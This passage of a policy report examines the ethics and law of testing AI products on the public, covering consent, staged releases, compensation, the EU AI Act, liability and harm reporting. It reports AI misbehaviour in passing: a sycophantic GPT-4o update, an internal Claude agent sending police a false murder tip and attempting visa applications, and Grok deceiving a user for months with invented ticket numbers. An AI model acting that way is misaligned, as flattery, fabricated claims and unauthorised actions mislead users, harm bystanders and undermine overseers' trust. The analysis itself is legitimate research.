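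Barnes approached Anthropic for comment, but his article contains no reply. The company has since published some evidence. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. The time people spent with Claude was almost unrelated to their well-being. Their confidence in their own capabilities fell slightly overall, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, but fell more, by 0.27 points, among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no sign that changes in their use of Claude explained the fall.

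This was an ethical way to collect evidence, since Anthropic paid the participants. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group of people who did not use AI. The study was also too small to find rare harms. If 0.07% of Claude's users showed signs of psychosis or mania, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, the first survey would include one or two of them, and they might be among the 72% who did not complete the second.

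### Does accepting the terms count as consent?

Consent normally requires people to know what they are agreeing to and to have a real chance to refuse. Someone who accepted ChatGPT's terms in 2023 could not have known that OpenAI would release an unusually flattering model two years later, and OpenAI did not know either. Accepting the terms can show that a user agreed to a service that would change, but not that they agreed to a particular risk.

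The design of the request also matters. In 2025, Anthropic asked existing users whether it could train models on their chats, and the switch that allowed it was on by default, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Users had a choice, but Anthropic cannot tell who chose to allow training and who just closed the window.

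A developer can fairly argue that asking for specific consent to every change would be useless, because users would see a request every few days and stop reading them. Telling people that they were testing a more flattering model would also change how they reacted to it. Most changes are trivial, and users who dislike them can leave. This is a good defence of testing two button colours or two answer layouts, but not of testing a change that might affect someone's health, because people can't leave to avoid a danger they don't know about.

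People may also enjoy what is harming them. Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto studied about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs or taking over their judgement. According to the Indian Express article *Users increasingly likely to follow AI chatbot's advice without question*, users tended to like exchanges that showed these signs at the time, but rated them poorly when they seemed to have acted on what the chatbot said. Their continued use was therefore poor evidence that they accepted the risk.

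For riskier changes, a developer could recruit a standing group of adult volunteers, tell them what kinds of harm to watch for, and let them return to the old version at any time. Even the large test in the psychosis example would need only 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Volunteers would probably be more enthusiastic and less vulnerable than other users, so the developer would still have to extend the change to other users gradually.

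### Harm now, benefit later

Developers can argue that every user benefits from earlier users' discovery of faults. Today's ChatGPT is safer partly because of what happened to people who used GPT-4o, and future users will benefit from today's complaints. If everyone takes a turn bearing the risk, the arrangement may be fair even without individual consent.

Suppose a fault would eventually harm 100 out of a million users, and a public trial that harms ten lets the developer fix it. If the risk falls equally on everyone, the trial cuts each person's chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, so everyone would have reason to agree to it in advance. But suppose the ten people harmed in the trial all come from a group of 1,000 users in crisis, while the later harms would have fallen on users at random. Each member of that group faces a 1 in 100 risk so that the others can avoid a 1 in 10,000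 risk.

Few of them would agree to that. But if the later harms would also have fallen on people in crisis, they would gain the most from the trial. Whether a trial is fair therefore depends on who is harmed in it and who would be harmed without it, and neither can be learned from an average over all users.

Anthropic's survey gives a small example of an unequal burden. HuffPost Greece reports that in the spring Claude gave flattering answers in 8% of conversations with women and 2.6% of those with men. By September the rates had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. Women may have asked about different subjects, but they were still exposed to the fault more often before Anthropic reduced it.

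The argument that later benefits justify the harm also fails if the developer does not learn from the harm or could have learned the same thing without it. It fails for people who die as well, because they cannot share in the later benefits.

### When the developer saw it coming

Doctors who run a clinical trial are supposed to be uncertain which treatment is better. A developer that already knows about a fault does not have that excuse for exposing users to it, even if it may still learn how often the fault occurs. Gretchen Krueger's claim that some of ChatGPT's harm "was foreseen" is therefore more serious than a complaint about inadequate testing. If she is right, OpenAI chose to accept the harm, or at least allowed it to happen.

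Companies foresee many problems in general terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) counts 88 risk factors in Anthropic's filing, and the first is that its models may take "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". Anthropic could reasonably say that such a warning does not mean it knew about a specific fault. If critics treated every general warning as an admission of guilt, companies would write fewer of them.

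But a general warning does create a duty to look for the specific fault and to tell the people at risk. Investors read a prospectus because their money is at stake. Barnes argues that Claude's users deserve the same warning, and Anthropic could easily give it to them in plain language. Once staff can reproduce a dangerous answer, as Krueger did, the company should fix it or restrict the product before releasing it more widely.

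Competition makes this harder. Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this to mean that the company will not slow down alone. If a careful company loses its customers to a careless one, the public may be less safe. That risk is a real reason for rules that bind every developer, but a much weaker reason for releasing a system with a known fault, because every company could make the same argument and the person harmed gets nothing from the company's market position.

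### Children, people in crisis and bystanders

Anthropic's prospectus says that minors may be more susceptible to harmful content. Adults can also become vulnerable for a time, such as after a bereavement or during a mental illness. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, about one in 300 involved a user made especially vulnerable by a crisis or disruption in their life. At that rate, many such people use a popular chatbot every day.

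The developer's best reply is that excluding teenagers could also hurt them. A chatbot that refuses to talk to a frightened teenager at night may leave them with nobody to talk to. Exclusion may also fail, because teenagers can lie about their age. Similarly, doctors who kept children out of drug trials later had to prescribe drugs that nobody had tested on children.

A developer can, however, keep vulnerable people out of an experiment without excluding them from the product. It could keep accounts that seem to belong to children on the older version until adults have used the new one for several weeks, and remove anyone who mentions suicide from an A/B test. This helps only if the older version is safer, and recent versions of GPT-4o may not have been. The developer would still need to test on young people eventually, but it could start with simulated users and then recruit a small group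 with their parents' permission.

Bystanders don't get to choose whether they are exposed to a test. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) quotes Phoenix residents who complained about Waymo's cars: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". The Insider reports that during an internal Anthropic test, Claude sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The people the tip might have implicated and the officers who might have spent time on it had no connection with the test.

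No new technology would ever reach the street if every bystander had a veto, and developers can point out that nobody asks every pedestrian to approve a new kind of car or delivery van. Representatives such as a city council, a regulator or a school district therefore have to decide for them, weighing the benefits against the risks and setting conditions. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to provide ways for the people affected to dissent before, during and after the main decisions. A complaints form that opens after the launch comes too late to meet that standard, as did the Zurich researchers' message to the moderators.

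The case for letting representatives accept risks on behalf of bystanders is weaker when the bystander gains nothing, as when Grok alters a woman's photo to show her undressed. No council could reasonably accept that risk for her, so the developer should refuse such requests unless she herself has given permission.

### Should the people harmed be compensated?

If millions of people benefit from a product that improved through its failures, it seems unfair not to compensate the few people those failures hurt. For this reason, van de Poel's conditions include compensation where harm cannot be reversed. Vaccines offer a precedent. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines out of a tax on each dose, without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

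Compensation would also give developers a reason to release more carefully. In the invented example at the start of this report, a fault harmed 190 people after a release to 1% of users and 4,150 after a release to everyone. If the developer paid them an average of $100,000 each, the bill would be $19 million in the first case and $415 million in the second. Spread over 100 million daily users, that is 19 cents or $4.15 per user.

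A developer can object that it often cannot know whether its product caused the harm. Someone who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot may have been ill for years, and the chatbot may have helped them for part of that time. If the developer had to pay in every such case, it might withdraw a service that does more good than harm, or stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all.

This is a strong objection to automatic payment for every death, but it doesn't apply equally to all harms. When Grok makes a sexual image of a real person, xAI's records can show that it did. For mental health harms, an independent fund could pay for treatment on weaker evidence than a court would require, and leave larger claims to the courts. The developer could pay into the fund according to how many people it exposed and how quickly it stopped exposing them.

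Compensation does not justify releasing a system with a fault the developer knew about, because the person harmed did not agree to sell their health or privacy.

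## Rules for testing on the public and reporting harm

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that tests an unfinished hiring system on European job applicants needs a regulator's approval and the applicants' consent. It can release a general chatbot as a "beta" without either, although many more people may use it, because the Act's rules for testing on people apply only to certain systems and only before they go on sale. Medicine controls exposure more consistently. Where no rule prevents a harm, liability law determines who pays for it, and incident reporting affects how soon anyone finds out.

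### What a declared test requires in Europe

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, education, lending or policing, or if it keeps certain regulated products safe. Article 60 lets developers test such systems in real-world conditions before selling them. The aim is to speed up development while protecting the people involved, according to *Recital 141* in the Act's preamble (AI Act Service Desk).

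| Safeguard | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Approved plan | Submit a plan to the national authority and, in most cases, register the test in an EU database. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer |
| Time limit | Finish within six months, or notify the authority of the reason for up to six more |
| Informed consent | Explain the test clearly, then obtain dated, documented consent |
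| Right to withdraw | Let people leave at any time without a reason or a penalty, and delete their personal data if they ask |
| Vulnerable people | Give appropriate protection to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability |
| Reversibility | Be able to reverse or ignore the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |

The consent rules are the most detailed. activeMind.legal's *Article 61* requires that people be told in advance what the test is for, how long they will take part and what inconvenience it may cause. They must also get a copy of their consent, a contact at the company and instructions for asking it to reverse or disregard a decision. Police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved.

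The developer must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until it does. It also remains liable for any damage.

Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. When an employer tests software that ranks job applications, a rejected applicant can ask a person to reconsider, but this won't help much if somebody else has already started the job. The employer could avoid the problem by running the software in shadow mode, as Tesla did with its driving software, and comparing its rankings with people's decisions. The Act mentions only age and disability as grounds for extra protection, so it is unclear whether an adult who has just lost a partner would qualify. Because the authority's silence counts as approval, a test can also go ahead without review if the authority has too few staff to read the plan.

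### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and left the consent rules in Article 61 unchanged.

A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft, trains and machinery. A state must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the European Commission. The developer must then agree a plan with the authority, so the authority's silence apparently does not count as approval. The framework must include Article 60's rules on consent, withdrawal and vulnerable people, but not its rule on reversibility. That omission is understandable because a collision can't be reversed, but it removes a safeguard where harm is most likely to be permanent. The consent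 rule may not protect bystanders either, because the Act defines the subject of a test as someone who participates in it, which probably excludes a pedestrian crossing the road in front of the car.

The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for finished high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those in regulated products. Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2026. On a plain reading, a developer can therefore sell a hiring system today without meeting the Act's main requirements, but must seek approval and consent if it declares that it is running a test. Data protection and discrimination law apply in both cases.

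### Why a "beta" is not a test

Article 60 applies only before a system goes on the market. Under the Act, a company puts a product on the market when it supplies it in the course of business, even for free, so a public beta counts as a release rather than a test. A general chatbot also usually falls outside the high-risk categories because its maker doesn't intend it for hiring or policing.

Other parts of the Act require developers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, and require the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But these rules don't require developers to start a test with a small group, ask users for consent or set an end date. Microsoft's waiting list for Bing's chatbot and OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o's flattering update were voluntary, and neither company would need a testing plan under Article 60 to do the same today.

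Developers can reasonably object to applying Article 60 to every update, because a chatbot changes every few weeks and a six-month plan for each update would delay repairs as well as faults. That objection does not rule out lighter rules for the riskiest updates.

The Omnibus does set such a rule for one kind of harm. Its ban on sexual images made without consent requires a developer to have adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using its system, and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Developers therefore have a legal duty in the European Union to look for this failure before release and to respond to it afterwards. The ban on child sexual abuse material also allows for legitimate red-teaming, since testers may have to try to produce such images to find out whether the safeguards work.

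### How drug trials widen exposure

A drug maker cannot put a new drug on sale to find out whether it is safe. It has to begin with a small trial, with the approval of a regulator and an ethics committee, and most trials require each participant's consent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes three phases before approval:

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
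| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug works, and look for side effects |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Confirm the benefit and find less common side effects |

If 3,000 people take a drug, a side effect that occurs in one person in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Rarer side effects usually appear only after approval, so drugmakers have to keep monitoring.

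Testing a drug on only a few people limits harm only if doctors also wait long enough between doses. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six volunteers an experimental antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six had received it by the time the reactions were clear, and all six became critically ill but survived. A British inquiry recommended leaving enough time between the first doses for reactions to appear. OpenAI's release of an update that made GPT-4o flattering had a similar weakness, because it reached all users in about a day.

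Large trials often have an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. It usually works with limits set in advance. Suppose doctors would expect two heart attacks among 1,000 patients who don't take the drug. The committee could stop after four heart attacks or wait for six:

| Stop if 1,000 patients have | Chance of stopping a harmless drug | Chance of stopping a drug that triples the risk |
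|---|---|---|
| 4 or more heart attacks | 14% | 85% |
| 6 or more heart attacks | 1.7% | 55% |

(These figures treat heart attacks as independent events.)

Neither limit is perfect, but choosing one in advance forces the committee to decide how many false alarms it will accept to protect patients. It also makes it harder for a company to explain away bad results later. In 2019, OpenAI said that misuse might change its plans for GPT-2, but it set no such limit.

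### A change plan agreed in advance

If the maker of an AI medical device had to seek new approval for every significant update, patients might wait months for a safer version. Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If a later change follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

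Take an invented example of software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners. Each new version must pass three tests on 1,000 X-rays that the maker has never used for training. The lowest plausible result also has to be good enough, so that a lucky score doesn't count as a pass. If the software gets a share *p* of *n* images right, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is approximately

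*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Test | Minimum for the lower limit | Result of the retrained version | Lower limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds collapsed lungs | 88% | 372 of 400 (93%) | 90.5% | Pass |
| Clears healthy lungs | 85% | 546 of 600 (91%) | 88.7% | Pass |
| Finds collapsed lungs on images from portable scanners | 80% | 68 of 80 (85%) | 77.2% | Fail |

The maker therefore has to keep the old version in use, even though the new one does well on average. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so the third test protects a vulnerable group. The maker could retrain the software again or collect more images from portable scanners, since 85% might pass with a larger sample. It would need new approval for the software to read scans of children or recommend treatment, because the plan doesn't cover those uses.

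The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Such a plan is harder to write for a chatbot with thousands of uses than for software that only reads X-rays. But OpenAI could have listed changes to ChatGPT's tone and required each to pass a test for sycophancy. The flattering update might then have failed, even if users liked it.

### Who pays for what a release teaches

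Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. In the invented example above, a chatbot fault harmed 190 people after a release to 1% of users and 4,150 after a release to everyone. At $100,000 per injury, a staged release would prevent $396 million of harm if the fault exists. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected saving is $19.8 million. If staging would also cost the company $50 million in delayed sales, a court might find it reasonable to release the chatbot to everyone at once. In that case, if the fault then appears, the 4,150 people harmed would bear the losses themselves.

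Under strict liability, the developer would pay them $415 million even if it had been careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

Under strict liability, the company in the chatbot example would still expect to save money by skipping a staged release. But it would pay for the harm it learned from, and could spread that cost over its customers. It would also have a stronger reason to check whether the chance of a fault was 5%, because staging would be cheaper if the chance were above about 12.6%. Under negligence law, a company that skips a cheap and obvious test may also have to pay, but the injured person must show that the test existed and that a reasonable company would have run it. That is difficult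 when only the company knows which tests it considered.

There are several objections to strict liability:

- It does not prove what caused an injury, which would remain a difficulty in the ChatGPT lawsuits.
- A disaster could cost more than the developer owns. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers have little data from which to set a price.
- Developers would pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit, so they might withdraw useful products.
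- Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer would remain responsible for copies of its model that it can no longer control.
- He also warns that it could push AI companies into their customers' markets. If a developer had to pay for whatever a bank did with its model, it might prefer to offer the banking service itself.

The objection about open-source AI is only partly convincing, because a developer that can't withdraw its model after publishing it has more reason to be careful beforehand. The objection about lost benefits is stronger, and it supports limiting strict liability to serious injuries, or to bystanders, who did not choose the product and may gain nothing from it.

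The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The directive explicitly covers software, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Bystanders and people with medically recognised psychological injuries can also claim. A privacy violation alone is not enough, so a woman whose picture Grok edited to undress her would have to show such an injury or use other laws.

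Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update the manufacturer controls or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer therefore can't defend a dangerous update by showing that the original version was safe.

A manufacturer can, however, avoid liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available, either at release or while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. The company's own knowledge does not matter. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. Where the defence remains, the first people harmed by an undiscoverable fault bear their own losses. But the maker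 of a hosted chatbot keeps control of it after launch, so it can't rely on the defence once research makes the fault discoverable. The directive came too late to apply to GPT-4o, but the defence would probably not have covered its flattering update, because tests for sycophancy already existed.

### What developers must report

Legal duties to report harm vary with the product and the place:

| Who must report | What they report | Deadline after becoming aware |
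|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Makers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" |
| Large AI developers in California | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
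| Medical device makers in the United States | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

California's law concentrates on catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that encouraged one person's suicide. The European duty on model makers is more likely to cover such a case, because serious incidents under it include deaths to which the model contributed indirectly. Under the Omnibus, some reports also go straight to the Commission's AI Office, including those about high-risk systems from a company that also made the underlying model. The office can then notice a pattern that each of the 27 national authorities might see only in part.

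All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. In the earlier exposure example, the developer noticed one harm in 50, so it could report every harm it knew about on time and still leave out 147 of the first 150. A duty to report known incidents can discourage a company from looking for others, unless the law also requires it to search.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an internal agent had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither did much damage, since the applications were incomplete and the police system flagged the tip as spam. But Kahn reports that Anthropic told the authorities only months after the incidents, apparently because it had only recently found them in its logs. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose known incidents immediately and help the organisations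 affected. The order should shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but it doesn't require companies to discover incidents sooner.

### What the public can report

Outside reports can reveal a harm that trials missed, as happened with RotaShield, a vaccine for infants. In its trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated children developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with 1 of 4,633 others, a difference that chance could easily explain. American doctors began giving the vaccine in 1998, and by July 1999 the national reporting system, VAERS, had received 15 reports of the condition. These reports gave researchers a specific risk to investigate, though they did not prove that the vaccine caused the condition. Health officials recommended a pause, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

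*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar systems for AI. Anyone affected by a product, including users' relatives, could report a bad experience. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator could run the system, looking for patterns in the reports and acting when it found one. The researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories, which rarely show how often a particular product fails.

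Suppose 4% of the reports about a chatbot's old version concern medical advice, and 8% of those about the new version do. The organisation can see that something may have changed without knowing how many people use the chatbot. Comparing shares also helps allow for publicity, which tends to increase reports of every kind. But if a newspaper has just written about bad medical advice, more users may report that problem in particular. The organisation then has to run its own tests on the model or ask the developer for a sample of conversations.

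Without such a system, developers depend partly on complaints that spread on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that this favours faults that make funny screenshots, such as GPT-4o's flattery, over less dramatic ones. Even so, public posts can contain early signs. In related work, Dai and colleagues analysed a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They say anyone could have detected the trend almost as it happened.

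Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues searched Reddit on a much larger scale for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). The team, mostly from Google, used an AI model to sort 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and classified about 575,000 as describing harms or serious worries about AI. They grouped these into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. The posts covered the risks on experts' lists and more specific problems, including different kinds of privacy violation. Complaints grew about agents that breached users' privacy or security, employers that adopted AI too early, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion. A developer that tests only for dangerous answers would miss this grief, which comes from withdrawing the product.

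When the researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had selected, about 15 did not describe AI harms. That suggests roughly 170,000 mistakes among the 575,000, though later steps may have removed some. They also checked 50 rejected posts, and judging by their figures, one should have been included. At that rate the model could have missed up to about 100,000 more, but one error in 50 gives only a very rough estimate. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues therefore treat the posts as early warnings, not as a measure of how common each harm is.

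The same caution applies to a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the study used posts on X to identify nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems appeared to deceive or disobey people. In one, Grok told a user for months that staff were reviewing the user's proposed edits to an online encyclopedia, and invented ticket numbers, though no review process existed. A short test would probably not have shown that the deception could last that long. The researchers found almost five times as many incidents at the end of the period as at the start, but people were also using more agents and may have become more willing to post about them.

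A public reporting system could also attract false reports from rivals or from people angry about a price rise. Its operators would have to spend money checking reports and protecting private conversations. But even a simple version might have helped Microsoft with the early complaints about Sydney. A form that recorded the product's name would have grouped these complaints together, and a rule for acting on repeated complaints would have required somebody at Microsoft to read them before the launch.
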